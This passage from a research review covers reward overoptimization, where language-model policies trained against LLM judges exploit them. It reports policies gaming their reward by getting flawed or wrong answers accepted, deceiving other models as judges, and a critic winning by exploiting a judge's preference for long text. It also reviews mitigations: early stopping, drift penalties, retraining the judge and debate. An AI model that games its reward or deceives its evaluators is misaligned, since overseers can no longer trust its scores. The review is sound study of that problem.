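Wang also chose two comparisons in advance. One compared the 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter one. The first judge had the larger lead over its policy, so under the gap explanation, exploitation should have taken at least as long to reach the chosen threshold. But it reached it 3.5 times sooner, after about 26 steps rather than 90. The second comparison showed the same pattern, with a factor of 1.9.

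Twelve pairings can't settle the question, because the judge's AUC and its gap over the policy hardly vary independently. Wang defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's initial accuracy. With only two policies, the second term takes only two values, so a judge with a higher AUC almost always has a larger gap. The difference between the two correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. Even that interval is too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies.

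All but one of the judges were also at least as large as their policies. The exception, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters, solved nearly as many problems as its policy (58.5% against 61%) and came from another model generation. Wang's experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, where the gap would matter most.

Other evidence doesn't separate the explanations well either. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. But this change both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap between judge and policy. Gao and colleagues changed only the policy, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, and found that true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. That favours the judge's quality as the explanation,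 but two policy sizes are too few to rule out an effect of the gap.

A judge's initial quality doesn't fully explain how well it holds up. Among Wang's judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the one from Qwen held up far better than the one from OLMo. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a more accurate version that had received extra training. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one, because the more accurate judge was more likely to accept the flaws the policy produced. A clearer test would train many policies, from much weaker than the judge to much stronger, on one fixed judge.

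### Stopping early

If Kenton and colleagues had stopped training at the right moment, they would have kept the 72.6% that their judge made possible. They could find that moment only because they had correct answers to check against. The judge's score keeps rising after that point, so it can't show when to stop, and developers use judges mostly where correct answers are scarce.

A developer could estimate $J$ by periodically labeling a small sample of the policy's current answers. With 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, if the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but not to tell 0.05 from zero. The labels must come from a better source than the judge, and each check needs new ones.

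A second language model is not a reliable check on the first. Zhou had models that had taken no part in training judge the self-trained Qwen policy's answers. A Gemma judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and a Llama judge's from 48% to 57%. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before deciding were harder to exploit, but policies trained on them earned high scores partly by learning answers that also deceived other language models.

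Training statistics don't reveal the peak either. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on fixed pairs, neither the loss nor the accuracy at classifying pairs predicted the policy's win rate well.

Early stopping also can't create a gain that training with the judge never produced. It would have prevented the losses in Wang's runs, but even the best checkpoint was only 0.037 above the start when averaged over a pairing's runs, though single runs gained up to 0.085.

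### Limiting drift

Most training methods can penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty acted much like early stopping. The policy moved less, but its true quality at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

How much drift is safe depends partly on how much data the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the judge has learned from $M$ comparisons, a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may drift by at most $K$, the expected gain in true quality is at most

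$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Nothing in the data supports preferring any other answer, so the policy can do no better than the best of these. The expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, more drift can't raise the limit and may lead to overoptimization.

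The limit grows slowly with data. If $pM$ is 1,000, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a thousand times as much data raises this to only 5.4. Doubling the data justifies only 0.7 more units of drift. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard. The formula's shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

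The theory assumes that the comparisons are correct or contain only random errors. A judge that learned from consistently biased labels may mislead the policy at a smaller distance from its starting point. The penalty also holds back good changes, and a policy may need to move far from its starting point to learn a new skill.

### Updating the judge

Instead of keeping the policy near the answers that the judge knows, a developer can retrain the judge on the policy's new answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds with a newly trained judge in each, its final quality should be

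$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Going from one round to four adds $1.39\,\beta d$, and going from four to eight adds half as much. The estimate assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled new answers in place of people. Overoptimization weakened with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

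The reward models worked best when they were trained on the pairs from all rounds so far, so each round of training takes more compute than the last. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable but discarded earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from exploiting the reward model early on.

The harder part is getting fresh labels from a trustworthy source. Human labelers have to judge answers that training has already optimized to look good, and they may make the same mistakes as the judge.

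Zhou improved the judge without new labels by having it commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. When Zhou used this method as the reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero throughout self-training. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems when free to reason. A judge that commits independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so the method works best where the judge is already a good solver and offers little help with problems beyond its ability.

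### Adding a critic

Debate uses the policy's own ability to help the judge. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested, the model first writes a solution as the solver, then argues as the critic that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both before voting. If a share $r$ of the votes accept the solution, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$, so the critic gains by exposing errors that the judge would have missed.

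With a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, which closes 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and the 77.3% from true rewards. This 2-point difference comes from four runs with a critic and three without, and its reported certainty of 99.9% is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. The stronger and more important result is that with a critic, accuracy levelled off after the peak instead of falling, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

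Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's word count, to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, the critic used emphatic language and quibbled about the wording of problems. A 150-word limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error.

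Debate also slows training. Only half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Some simpler changes failed. A critic that did not learn along with the solver was no better than no critic. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster.

An untrained critic can still improve verdicts on answers that nobody has optimized against the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems without training any of them. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge accept wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when the solver argued alone, while it rejected correct answers about as often. In the other two pairs, the critic had no effect. The critic helped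 only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

In that study, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further exchanges added nothing measurable. Further exchanges can matter more during training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique.

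Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in training prevents it. Debate does not remove this problem, because both roles are still rewarded for convincing the same fixed judge. When Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict.
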